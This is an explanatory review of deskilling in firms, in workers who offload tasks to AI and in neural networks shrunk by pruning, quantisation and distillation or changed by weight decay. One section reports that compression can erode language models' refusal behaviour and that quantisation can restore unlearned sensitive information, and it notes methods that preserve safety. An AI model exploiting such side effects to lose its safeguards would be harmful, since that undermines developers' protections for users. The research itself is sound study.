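Athow (2025) applies the accounting case to the AI systems that firms now use for a wider range of office work. Athow writes that deskilling, once regarded as the natural shedding of obsolete tasks, can leave employees unable to do essential work when the automation fails. The AccComp software did one job very reliably. A system that does many jobs less reliably could cause wider losses of skill, or its mistakes could keep employees alert.

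An AI system can both answer a question and teach someone to answer it, so its effect on learning in Garicano's model depends on which falls further, the cost of asking or the cost of learning. From the starting point in the earlier table, if AI halves only the cost of asking, workers should learn nothing, because even the most common problem then costs at least as much to learn as to ask about. If AI also halves the cost of learning, they should learn exactly as much as before. At AccComp, the accountants used the software's answers rather than the explanations offered with them.

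The model also assumes that whoever gives the answers is always right and always available. If an AI system makes mistakes, knowing the subject is still useful for catching them, even when nobody does the task by hand. If another company owns the system, the firm may lose access to it or have to pay more. The more likely these problems are, the more valuable it is to keep some expertise inside the firm.

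The consequences may be greatest for people at the start of their careers. Junior employees traditionally handle common problems and learn the rare ones from their seniors. If AI handles the common problems, a firm gets less work from its juniors while it trains them, and they may then leave for a competitor. Each firm would then rather hire experts trained elsewhere. This can look sensible to each firm because it assumes it could still hire an expert if needed, as AccComp could call on the consultants who had kept the skill it lost. But if most firms stop training at the same time, there will be fewer experts to hire, and rebuilding the skill will cost all the firms more than they expected when they let it go.

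## Workers: trials and clinical data on skills handed to machines

Whether a worker should hand a task to a machine depends on how accurate each is, how much effort each option takes, and how likely the worker is to need the skill again. In simple laboratory tasks, psychologists can calculate the best choice and compare it with what people do. Evidence on what happens to the skill afterwards comes mainly from studies of doctors, students and programmers who have worked with AI.

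### Leaving out part of the problem

People save mental effort even when they have no tool to rely on. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people choose which features of a task to think about before they plan. If $c$ is the set of features they consider, its value is

$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|,$$

where $\pi_c$ is the best plan for the simplified task, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan works in the real one, and $|c|$ is the number of features considered. Suppose someone crossing a maze loses one unit for every step and one for every obstacle they think about. An obstacle is then worth thinking about only if ignoring it would add more than one step.

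In the first experiment, 161 people steered a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported being more aware of the obstacles the model predicted they would consider. People might have remembered whatever was near their path, so Ho and colleagues also designed mazes in which some obstacles lay far from the best route but mattered for choosing it. The model again predicted what people remembered, and it added more to the prediction than any of ten alternative explanations.

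Ignoring an obstacle gives up almost no option value, because the obstacle stays on the screen and the person can consider it later if needed. But Ho and colleagues leave open how people find a good simplification without first thinking through the whole maze, which would take the effort they are trying to save.

### Remembering or setting a reminder

*Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (2024) models a similar choice, between holding something in memory and setting a reminder. In the model, memory has limited capacity, so each item held there leaves less room for others. Setting a reminder takes a little physical effort, but reminders have almost unlimited capacity.

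*Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* describes a common test of how well people choose between memory and reminders. Participants drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but must remember to drag a few special circles to a different edge. They can rely on memory for the full reward or set reminders for a smaller one. In *Microstructural organization of superior longitudinal fasciculus and cingulum bundle*, participants handled about 60% of the special circles correctly from memory and 96% with reminders. On average, they would therefore earn more points with reminders whenever the smaller reward is more than $0.60/0.96$, or about 63%, of the full reward.

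People tend to use more reminders than is optimal. According to the review *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, one reason is that they underestimate their own memory. But people still used too many reminders after researchers made them overconfident with easy practice and positive feedback. People may also want to avoid mental effort, and *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting* suggests that some prefer steadier results or don't want to look stupid. Chiu and Gilbert (2023) found in *Influence of the physical effort of reminder-setting on strategic offloading* that people set fewer reminders when doing so took more physical effort. Training people to judge their own memory has had mixed results, but in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, Ngai and Gilbert (2026) brought people's choices closer to the best policy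 with just five practice trials.

The best policy in these experiments is the one that earns the most points. Someone who dislikes mental effort may reasonably give up a few points to avoid it, so using more reminders than that policy calls for isn't necessarily a mistake. The calculation also leaves out later needs, since participants don't have to remember where the circles went after the experiment. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* found that offloading improved performance on the task but weakened later memory. The policy that earns the most points may therefore be wrong for someone who will need the material again.

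### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill by using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for detecting polyps in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on. The study compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

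| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who were used to the AI's help became less focused and motivated without it.

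A before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This freed capacity for patients on the waiting list, and the number of examinations in the study almost doubled. Busier doctors may have inspected each patient more quickly, but the researchers had no data on inspection times. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, which is to be expected if its initial rate was partly luck.

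The detection rate with AI on is another reason for caution. It was lower than the rate before the doctors had AI, though not significantly, whereas randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Either the doctors lost so much skill that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else lowered detection whether the AI was on or off.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among inexperienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Among experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate after AI did not differ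 significantly from the rate before it in either group.

A moderate loss of skill is still possible. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI period were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. The adjusted figure in the Polish study was 0.69, which is below that range, so a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway. However, the two studies counted different growths. The inexperienced doctors also gained more than a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

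The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them again, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm from AI may disappear once doctors stop using it. If so, the Polish doctors may have kept their skill but applied it less carefully.

### Learning with an assistant

Randomised trials avoid the problem of other changes over time, because both groups work under the same conditions. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial for the AI company Anthropic in which 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions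 about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

Anthropic reports that the AI group finished about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some programmers spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six ways programmers used the assistant.

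| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

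The twelve people who used AI in one of the three ways that preserved learning averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. But the groups were tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the later trials that found harm, with three experiments and 1,222 people. In the first experiment, people solved twelve fraction problems with or without an assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

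This comparison was flawed. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could pass that test without being able to do fractions. In the second experiment, they screened everyone beforehand without AI. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%) but remained statistically significant. The difference in skipping was no longer significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% against 89%.

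In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. The two groups had similar scores before the experiment.

A trial at an American college found that AI helped students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that difference could be due to chance. The students who had AI do the work for them submitted much better essays at first, but their advantage was gone a week later.

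Study time helps explain why the trials disagree. In the trial with college students, both groups worked for about the same time, and those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI wrote better code but scored 41% on a quiz about it, compared with 53% for those without. They had spent about six minutes on one task, while those without AI spent about eleven. AI can therefore reduce learning just by letting people finish sooner.

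How people use AI also matters. Contractor and Reyes review six randomized experiments that steered some learners towards using AI to understand the material, for example by having the assistant withhold answers. In four of them, those learners did better on later tests.

### Skills lost, never formed or exchanged

None of these trials shows that people lost a skill they once had. The programmers had never used the library, so those who learned less had forgone a new skill. The adults in Liu and colleagues' experiments could already do fractions, and 15 minutes with an assistant is unlikely to have erased that ability. Skipping more problems accounts for about half of the gap in each experiment, which suggests that they partly stopped trying. Only the Polish study may have found a real loss in experienced workers, and its result could also reflect inattention or a change in workload.

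Workers may also lose one skill while gaining another, such as becoming worse at writing code but better at checking it. The trials provide little evidence of this because they mostly tested the old skill. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that this exchange may be hard to make, since their AI group was worst at finding errors, which programmers need to do when checking an AI's work. In other cases, AI may help people build the skill it assists with. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors trained with AI performed better in later independent colonoscopies than those trained without it, though the study covered only six doctors. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial in which a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

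### Was it rational to let the skill go?

Handing the work to the AI was probably rational for some of Shen and Tamkin's programmers. They were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as possible, and many may never have needed the library again. Having the AI write everything took 2.5 minutes less than asking it only about concepts. If learning the library later would take 20 minutes, handing over the work saves time on average only if the chance of having to learn it is below one in eight. A programmer who expects to maintain the code is therefore better off asking only about concepts.

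The evidence on whether people know what they are giving up is mixed. The programmers without AI reported learning more than those with it, so the AI users may have noticed that they were learning less. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students who had been allowed to use AI estimated that it had raised their scores on the later test by 3 points, close to the measured 3.9, but students who had not been allowed to use it thought it would have raised theirs by 25.5. Experts can misjudge the effect too. The Polish researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected a small effect at most and had assumed that experienced doctors would be less affected.

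It is unclear whether a lost skill comes back with practice. The Norwegian results are consistent with a quick recovery, but equally consistent with the doctors never having lost any skill. Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately after removing the assistant, so their experiments can't show how long the effect lasts.

The person who saves effort by using a tool often doesn't bear the consequences when it fails. A student who can't do fractions without AI will struggle in the next course, but when a doctor misses an adenoma, the patient is harmed. If the entire fall in detection in the Polish study was real, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 60 fewer patients per thousand. The average number of advanced adenomas they found hardly changed, so the extra missed growths may mostly have been less dangerous. Even so, a doctor could reasonably find it easier to rely on the AI,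 while the patient would have preferred a doctor who had kept practicing without it.

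## Neural networks made smaller by their designers: pruning, quantisation and distillation

A company that offers a language model to the public needs memory and computing power for every answer. It can reduce both by pruning, quantising or distilling a trained network. Researchers can measure the resulting loss of capability more precisely than in animals or firms, because they can test a network before and after and know exactly what they removed.

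### Choosing which weights to remove

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts them to make the network's error $E$ on its training examples as small as possible, and pruning then sets some of them to zero. Removing the smallest weights seems natural, but around 1990 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, showed that size alone is a poor guide. If each weight $u_i$ changes by a small amount $\delta u_i$, the error changes by roughly

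$$\delta E \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i + \tfrac12\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j.$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of the error as weight $i$ changes, $h_{ii}$ is its curvature, and $h_{ij}$ measures how two weights interact. At the end of training the error is at a minimum, where all the slopes are zero, so the first sum disappears. Le Cun and colleagues also ignored the interactions. Removing weight $k$ changes it by $-u_k$, which leaves

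$$s_k = \tfrac12 h_{kk}u_k^2.$$

They called this the weight's saliency. A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 0.1 has a saliency of 0.0125, while a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 4 has a saliency of 0.02. The second weight is a fifth the size of the first, but removing it does more damage.

Their method is to train the network, delete the weights with the lowest saliency, retrain and repeat. In a network that read handwritten digits, they deleted about 1,500 of 2,578 adjustable weights with almost no increase in error after retraining. Deleting weights at random did so much damage that they couldn't show the results on the same graph.

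They wanted to improve accuracy on new examples as well as save computation. With few training examples, a network with too many weights can fit the quirks of those examples and do worse on new ones. When they removed a whole layer, and with it half the weights, from an earlier version of the digit reader, the network misclassified slightly fewer new digits. Free disposal fails here regardless of upkeep, because training uses the extra weights whether or not they help. For today's language models, which train on trillions of words, the main reason to prune is the cost of running them.

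The saliencies predicted the damage well for only the first 800 or so deletions, partly because weights do interact. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* presents a successor, Optimal Brain Surgeon, that accounts for interactions and adjusts the remaining weights. Suppose two weights of 0.1 do nearly the same job, so that each has a curvature of 4 and their interaction is 3.9. Each has a saliency of 0.02. If the other weight can grow to compensate, deleting one adds only about 0.001 to the error. Deleting both adds 0.079, almost twice the sum of their saliencies. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes a similar danger in language models, where pruning can remove both the parts that retrieve information and the parts that would have compensated for their loss.

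Two methods now common for language models simplify these ideas. SparseGPT uses curvature to choose which weights to remove, then adjusts the rest, while Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input. Both need a sample of text, called calibration data, to estimate which weights matter.

### Storing weights with fewer bits

Developers commonly store language models with 16 bits per weight. After quantisation to four bits, a weight can take only 16 values, so the developer chooses a step size $s$ and replaces each weight $w$ with the nearest multiple of it,

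$$\hat w = s\cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s).$$

If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, 0.234 becomes 0.2, and no weight between −0.7 and 0.7 changes by more than 0.05. But the fixed number of steps has to reach the largest weight. If the group also includes a weight of 7, the step size rises to 1 and most of the other weights become zero. The GPTQ method therefore often gives each group of 128 weights its own step size, and it adjusts weights it hasn't yet rounded to offset earlier rounding errors. Each bit removed roughly doubles the step size, so quality can collapse between four bits and two.

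### Training a small network to imitate a large one

Pruning and quantisation alter a copy of a network, whereas distillation trains a different one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, noticed that the probabilities a network gives to unlikely answers contain useful information. A network that recognises a BMW in a photograph gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still a much larger one than it gives "carrot". A small network, the student, can learn from these probabilities as well as from the correct answers.

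To make the small probabilities count for more, Hinton and colleagues divide the large network's raw scores, or logits, $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Logits of 5, 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01 at a temperature of 1, and 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16 at a temperature of 4. At the higher temperature, the student can learn much more about how the second and third answers compare. Write $q_i(T)$ for the student's probabilities, and let $y_i$ be 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The student's training minimises

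$$-(1-\lambda)\sum_i y_i \log q_i(1)\;-\;\lambda T^2\sum_i p_i(T)\log q_i(T).$$

The first term rewards correct answers, the second rewards imitating the large network (the teacher), and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Raising the temperature $T$ weakens the training signal from imitation by a factor of about $T^2$, and multiplying the second term by $T^2$ restores it.

In a test of recognising handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the usual way made 146. A network of the same smaller size made only 74 when it also learned from the probabilities the large network assigned to each digit. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the ordinary small network was trained without the large one's safeguards against overfitting. In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the small network's training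 examples. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like only from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for other digits.

A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights and fitted the formula

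$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\,d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

$L_S$ and $L_T$ are the student's and teacher's errors in predicting text, $N_S$ is the student's number of weights, and $D_S$ is the amount of text it trains on. $\tilde L_S$ is the error the student would have reached through ordinary training, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text. As the teacher improves, $L_T$ falls, which lowers the first term but raises the factor in front of that bracket, because a stronger teacher is harder to imitate. Beyond some point the second effect outweighs the first and the student gets worse, which researchers call the capacity gap.

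### How much can go

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, compared all three methods on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion weights. In the table, knowledge and reasoning are percentages of the original model's scores, and speed is in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

| Version | Size on disk | Tokens per second | Knowledge | Reasoning | Time to make |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
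| Original | 15.0 GB | 41,500 | 100% | 100% | |
| Half the weights pruned (Wanda) | 15.0 GB | 42,300 | 84% | 40% | 41 seconds |
| Two in every four weights pruned (Wanda) | 15.0 GB | 71,200 | 61% | 31% | 41 seconds |
| Four bits per weight (GPTQ) | 5.4 GB | 41,600 | 100% | 81% | 10 minutes |
| Half-size network, distilled (Minitron-Width) | 8.5 GB | 68,600 | 95% | 61% | about 120 hours |

Setting half the weights to zero, regardless of their position, saved almost no storage or computation, because the hardware still stored the zeros and multiplied by them. The model ran faster only when the zeros followed a regular pattern that the hardware could exploit, but imposing that pattern reduced its capability more. A designer can therefore give up capability without reducing the storage and computation a model needs.

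The damage also depends on the model and on the calibration data. Pruning half the weights in the same way left another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with 79% of its reasoning score. On a test of school mathematics, a version of Llama pruned with SparseGPT scored 36.9% when its designers calibrated the pruning on ordinary web text and 55% when they used reasoning problems. So part of the apparent fragility of reasoning comes from designers choosing calibration data that favours other abilities.

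Removing larger parts saves memory but can quickly degrade a general model. *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B's average score on six multiple-choice tests fell from 65.4% to 53.9% after a quarter of the model was removed, and to 37.4% after half was removed. Guessing would give about 33%, so the half-size model had lost nearly seven eighths of the original's advantage over guessing.

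Designers can remove more from mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many alternative subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, removed experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B while trying to keep its ability to write code. The model has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight of them at a time, along with one that is always on. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

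| Experts kept | Weights | HumanEval+ (code) | MBPP+ (code) | Perplexity on general chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.0 billion | 89.0% | 77.2% | 5.2 |
| 50% | 19.0 billion | 89.6% | 72.8% | 12.0 |
| 37.5% | 15.0 billion | 86.0% | 73.3% | 31.0 |
| 25% | 10.9 billion | 78.7% | 65.9% | 30.9 |

With half its experts removed, the model did as well as before on one coding test and 4.5 points worse on the other, but it became much worse at predicting ordinary conversation. The pruning specialised the model more than it lowered its general quality. Designers can also remove too many experts. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) describes a larger reasoning model that began to repeat itself in loops after its designers kept only 64 of 256 experts per layer.

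Quantisation usually does less harm than pruning for the memory it saves. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) cites a comparison of six small models in which four-bit storage reduced accuracy by at most 5.6%, while pruning three quarters of the weights reduced it by up to 48%. Jha found that quantising the whole model was at least as good as removing experts when memory allowed three or more bits per weight, but worse below that. Even two-bit storage can do less harm than it first appears to, since the penalty disappeared when Jha gave the models the results of running their code and one more try.

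### What goes first

An average can hide large losses in particular abilities. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways, including random noise, deleted layers and the methods designers use in practice. They tested the models on 16 tasks with short answers and described the share of an ability that survives as

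$$c = e^{-nh},$$

where $h$ is the strength of the damage and $n$ is the fragility of the ability. If damage leaves 80% of an ability with $n = 1$, it leaves 51% of one with $n = 3$ and 17% of one with $n = 8$.

The tasks failed in nearly the same order under different kinds of damage. Within a model, the orders under two kinds of random damage had a median correlation of 0.90, and the order under compression matched the order under random damage almost as well. A model lost an ability sooner if it had scored the right answer only slightly above the wrong ones, if the answer was rare in its training text, or if it had to write more of the answer itself. The order was less consistent for long answers such as code and multi-step reasoning. Under GPTQ, it also differed between models.

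A strict test can count a fact as lost when the model can still produce it but gets the format wrong. The task of writing an answer twice, separated by a comma, was eight times as fragile as the task of choosing it from a list. At moderate damage, 83% of the errors on the writing task broke the required format, and 79% of those still contained the right answer.

Correct guesses can hide part of a loss, just as strict formats can exaggerate one. After von Rad and colleagues pruned half of Llama's weights with Wanda, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 61.4% to 40.6%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model kept only 43% of its advantage over guessing, though it kept two thirds of its raw score. On the school mathematics test, where guessing hardly helps, it kept 25% of its score. Pruning therefore harmed reasoning more than factual knowledge, but the difference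 is smaller after correcting for guessing.

Researchers also disagree about whether rare facts are lost first. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested three models under 11 compression methods and found that accuracy often fell by a larger proportion on questions about famous subjects than on questions about obscure ones. Wang and Bagci point out that this comparison groups facts by how well known the subject is, whereas the rarity of the answer predicts the loss. An obscure person's occupation may be a common word such as "politician". In their data on capital cities, the frequency of the capital's name predicted which answers survived compression, while the frequency of the country's name had no clear independent effect.

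Wu and colleagues also counted answers that the original model had guessed correctly. Suppose a model scores 40% on famous subjects and 10% on obscure ones, and five percentage points of each score come from lucky guesses that survive compression. If the model then loses half of the facts it knew in each group, its scores fall to 22.5% and 7.5%. It keeps 56% of its accuracy on famous subjects and 75% on obscure ones, although it lost the same share of its knowledge of both. Wang and Bagci reduced this problem by testing only questions the intact model had answered correctly. Their result is the better guide to what compression removes first, though they tested only two kinds of factual question.

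Developers cannot easily tell what a model has lost through compression. Wu and colleagues found that models often remained fairly confident in answers that compression had made wrong. Wang and Bagci tried to detect lost content without using correct answers, but none of the signals they tested worked reliably across models. Like the managers at the accounting firm AccComp, a developer who relies on a compressed model may not notice that an ability is missing until someone needs it.

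### Losing safety behaviour, and removing abilities on purpose

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a compressed model can lose this behaviour while remaining useful. Across 17 combinations of model and method, von Rad and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how much performance a model kept and how much of its safety score it kept. When they pruned half the weights in the same way, Llama kept its full safety score and Qwen kept 77%. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that refusals in models that handle both images and text broke down sharply when designers pruned between 30% and 50% of the weights, but survived four-bit quantisation better.

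Designers can protect some of this behaviour if they measure it. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025), an ordinary method pruned 30% of Llama 2, and the resulting model accepted 35% of the requests it should have refused. A method that protected the parts involved in refusal reduced this to 22%.

Quantisation can also bring back sensitive information that developers had trained a model to forget. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a study in which quantisation restored up to 83% of such information. A likely explanation is that the training changes the weights only slightly, which hides the information without erasing it. If training moves a weight from 0.21 to 0.24 and quantisation then rounds to the nearest 0.1, both values become 0.2 and the change is lost.

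Designers sometimes prune a model to remove an ability rather than to save memory. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) removed about 3% of a model's weights in stages and cut unsafe answers to about 4% in two Mistral models without making them less useful. Removing 3% in a single uniform pass made a model much less useful. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) found that pruning redundant attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words to one another, made models recite much less of their training text, while their general performance held steady or improved. A developer may want this even if storing the text costs nothing, since a model that recites private or copyrighted text can harm others and expose the developer to lawsuits.

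### Why designers train large networks first

A network may need more capacity to learn a task than to perform it, so training a large network first can make sense even if a small one can do the job. Hinton and colleagues compared training and use to the stages of an insect's life, in which the larva is built for feeding and the adult for travel and reproduction. Training has to extract patterns from a huge amount of data but can run slowly, whereas a network in use has to answer quickly on limited hardware.

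*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) proposed that large networks learn well because they are more likely to contain a small part whose random starting values make learning easy, which it compared to a winning lottery ticket. Researchers trained a network, pruned it, and reset the surviving weights to the values they had before training. When they trained this smaller network on its own, it learned at least as fast as the full network and reached similar accuracy, sometimes with less than a fifth of the weights. This raised the hope that designers could find the winning part early and avoid training the rest.

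Later work complicated the idea. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues found that in larger networks, the surviving weights had to be reset to their values from shortly after the start of training instead of their initial values. Zhuang Liu and colleagues found that when designers remove whole groups of weights, the remaining network often learns just as well from new random values as from its original ones. The standard way to find a winning ticket also requires training the full network first, so it doesn't reduce the computation needed for training.

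Some researchers train small networks without looking for a winning ticket. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) lists, among other follow-up work, a method by Utku Evci and colleagues that keeps a network small throughout training but repeatedly replaces its weakest connections with new ones, so the network tries many connections over time. The method's success suggests that learning benefits more from having many connections to choose from than from having them all at once.

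The results on distillation suggest a more modest role for size, since a large network can make a small one easier to train but isn't strictly necessary. Busbridge and colleagues found that with enough data or computing power, a small language model trained in the ordinary way does at least as well as one that learned from a teacher. If the developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training always makes better use of the same computing power. Distillation is worthwhile when a teacher already exists or has other uses, and when the student's own training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. These findings concern how well a model predicts text overall, and particular skills may behave differently.

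### Who gains from a smaller network

The developer of a language model saves money by making it smaller. A model uses about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token in training and about two for each token in use. If it was trained on a trillion tokens, its use will have taken as much computation as its training once it has processed three trillion, which takes 300 days at ten billion tokens a day. After that, most of the computing bill comes from running the model, and a network with half the weights costs roughly half as much to run.

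The developer also risks little, because it can keep the original file and go back to it with almost no effort. Under the shedding rule, it should therefore use the smaller network whenever the savings exceed the value of the lost abilities. Someone who has only the compressed version, for instance on a phone, can't restore them.

A network does not choose to be pruned, quantised or distilled, so the abilities it loses are little evidence about whether agents seek capability. In distillation, no network loses any abilities, because the teacher is unchanged and the student never had the teacher's full abilities. (Networks can also lose abilities during training without any designer removing them.) If the loss serves any agent's goals, that agent is the company, which may become more capable by shrinking one of its models.

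The growth of computing power suggests that this is what usually happens. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in its *Data Insights* series that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. It also estimates that the computation used to train the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is rising about fourfold a year.

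Smaller models let developers do more with the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. A developer that grows this fast and also halves the computation each answer needs can give eight times as many answers after a year. It could instead use the savings to train a larger model, which might then be distilled into the next small one. These figures show that leading developers aren't shrinking models to manage with less computing power overall, though they don't show that compression causes the growth, which also depends on investment and better chips.

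## Neural networks that lose abilities during training

A network can lose an ability during training even if no one deliberately compresses the network. Developers supply only examples and a measure of success. The training process adjusts the weights without foresight, much as natural selection works, and it can build an ability and later remove it.

### Weight penalties as upkeep

Many developers train a network to keep its weights small as well as to make few errors. They add a penalty called weight decay, so that training minimises

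$$L(w) = E(w) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $E(w)$ is the average error on the training examples, $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights (the squared norm), and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers call a set of weights that together do one job a circuit. If a circuit shares no weights with the rest of the network, it is worth keeping only if it lowers the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Suppose a circuit lowers the error by 0.02 and has a squared norm of 50. At $\lambda = 0.001$ it costs 0.05, so training drops it. At $\lambda = 0.0001$ it costs 0.005, so training keeps it.

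This is the shedding rule's comparison of upkeep $c$ with average benefit $pb$. The benefit of 0.02 might come from a circuit that lowers the error by 2 on one example in a hundred. If such examples became ten times rarer, the benefit would fall to 0.002, and even the weaker penalty would remove the circuit. Option value does not enter the comparison, so a circuit that no current example needs will shrink, however useful it might be later. Ordinary gradient descent moves every weight in small steps in the direction that lowers $L$. With a step size of 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.001$, an unused weight loses 0.02% of its size per step and halves in about 3,500 steps.

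Circuits in real networks overlap, and training can weaken one without removing it. An animal uses energy to maintain idle neurons, but a large weight takes no more memory or electricity than a small one. Developers penalise large weights because doing so often improves results on new examples, so what a network loses depends partly on the penalty they choose.

### Switching to a general method and back

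The penalty can determine which of two methods a network uses for a task. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. A network can memorise the sums in its training set or learn a general method that works for any sum. It usually memorises first, which gives it perfect results on the training set and poor ones on all other sums. Much later it may switch to the general method, a change called grokking, and get the other sums right too.

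Training continues to change a network that already gets every training example right, because the error keeps falling as the network becomes more confident. A network becomes more confident by enlarging its weights, but this also increases the penalty, so training favours whichever circuit produces more confidence for its size. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every additional example, while a general one doesn't. Suppose memorising takes a squared norm of 0.01 per example and the general method takes 20 in total. Memorising then takes the smaller norm below 2,000 examples, and the general method does above that. The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, doesn't affect this threshold because it multiplies both norms.

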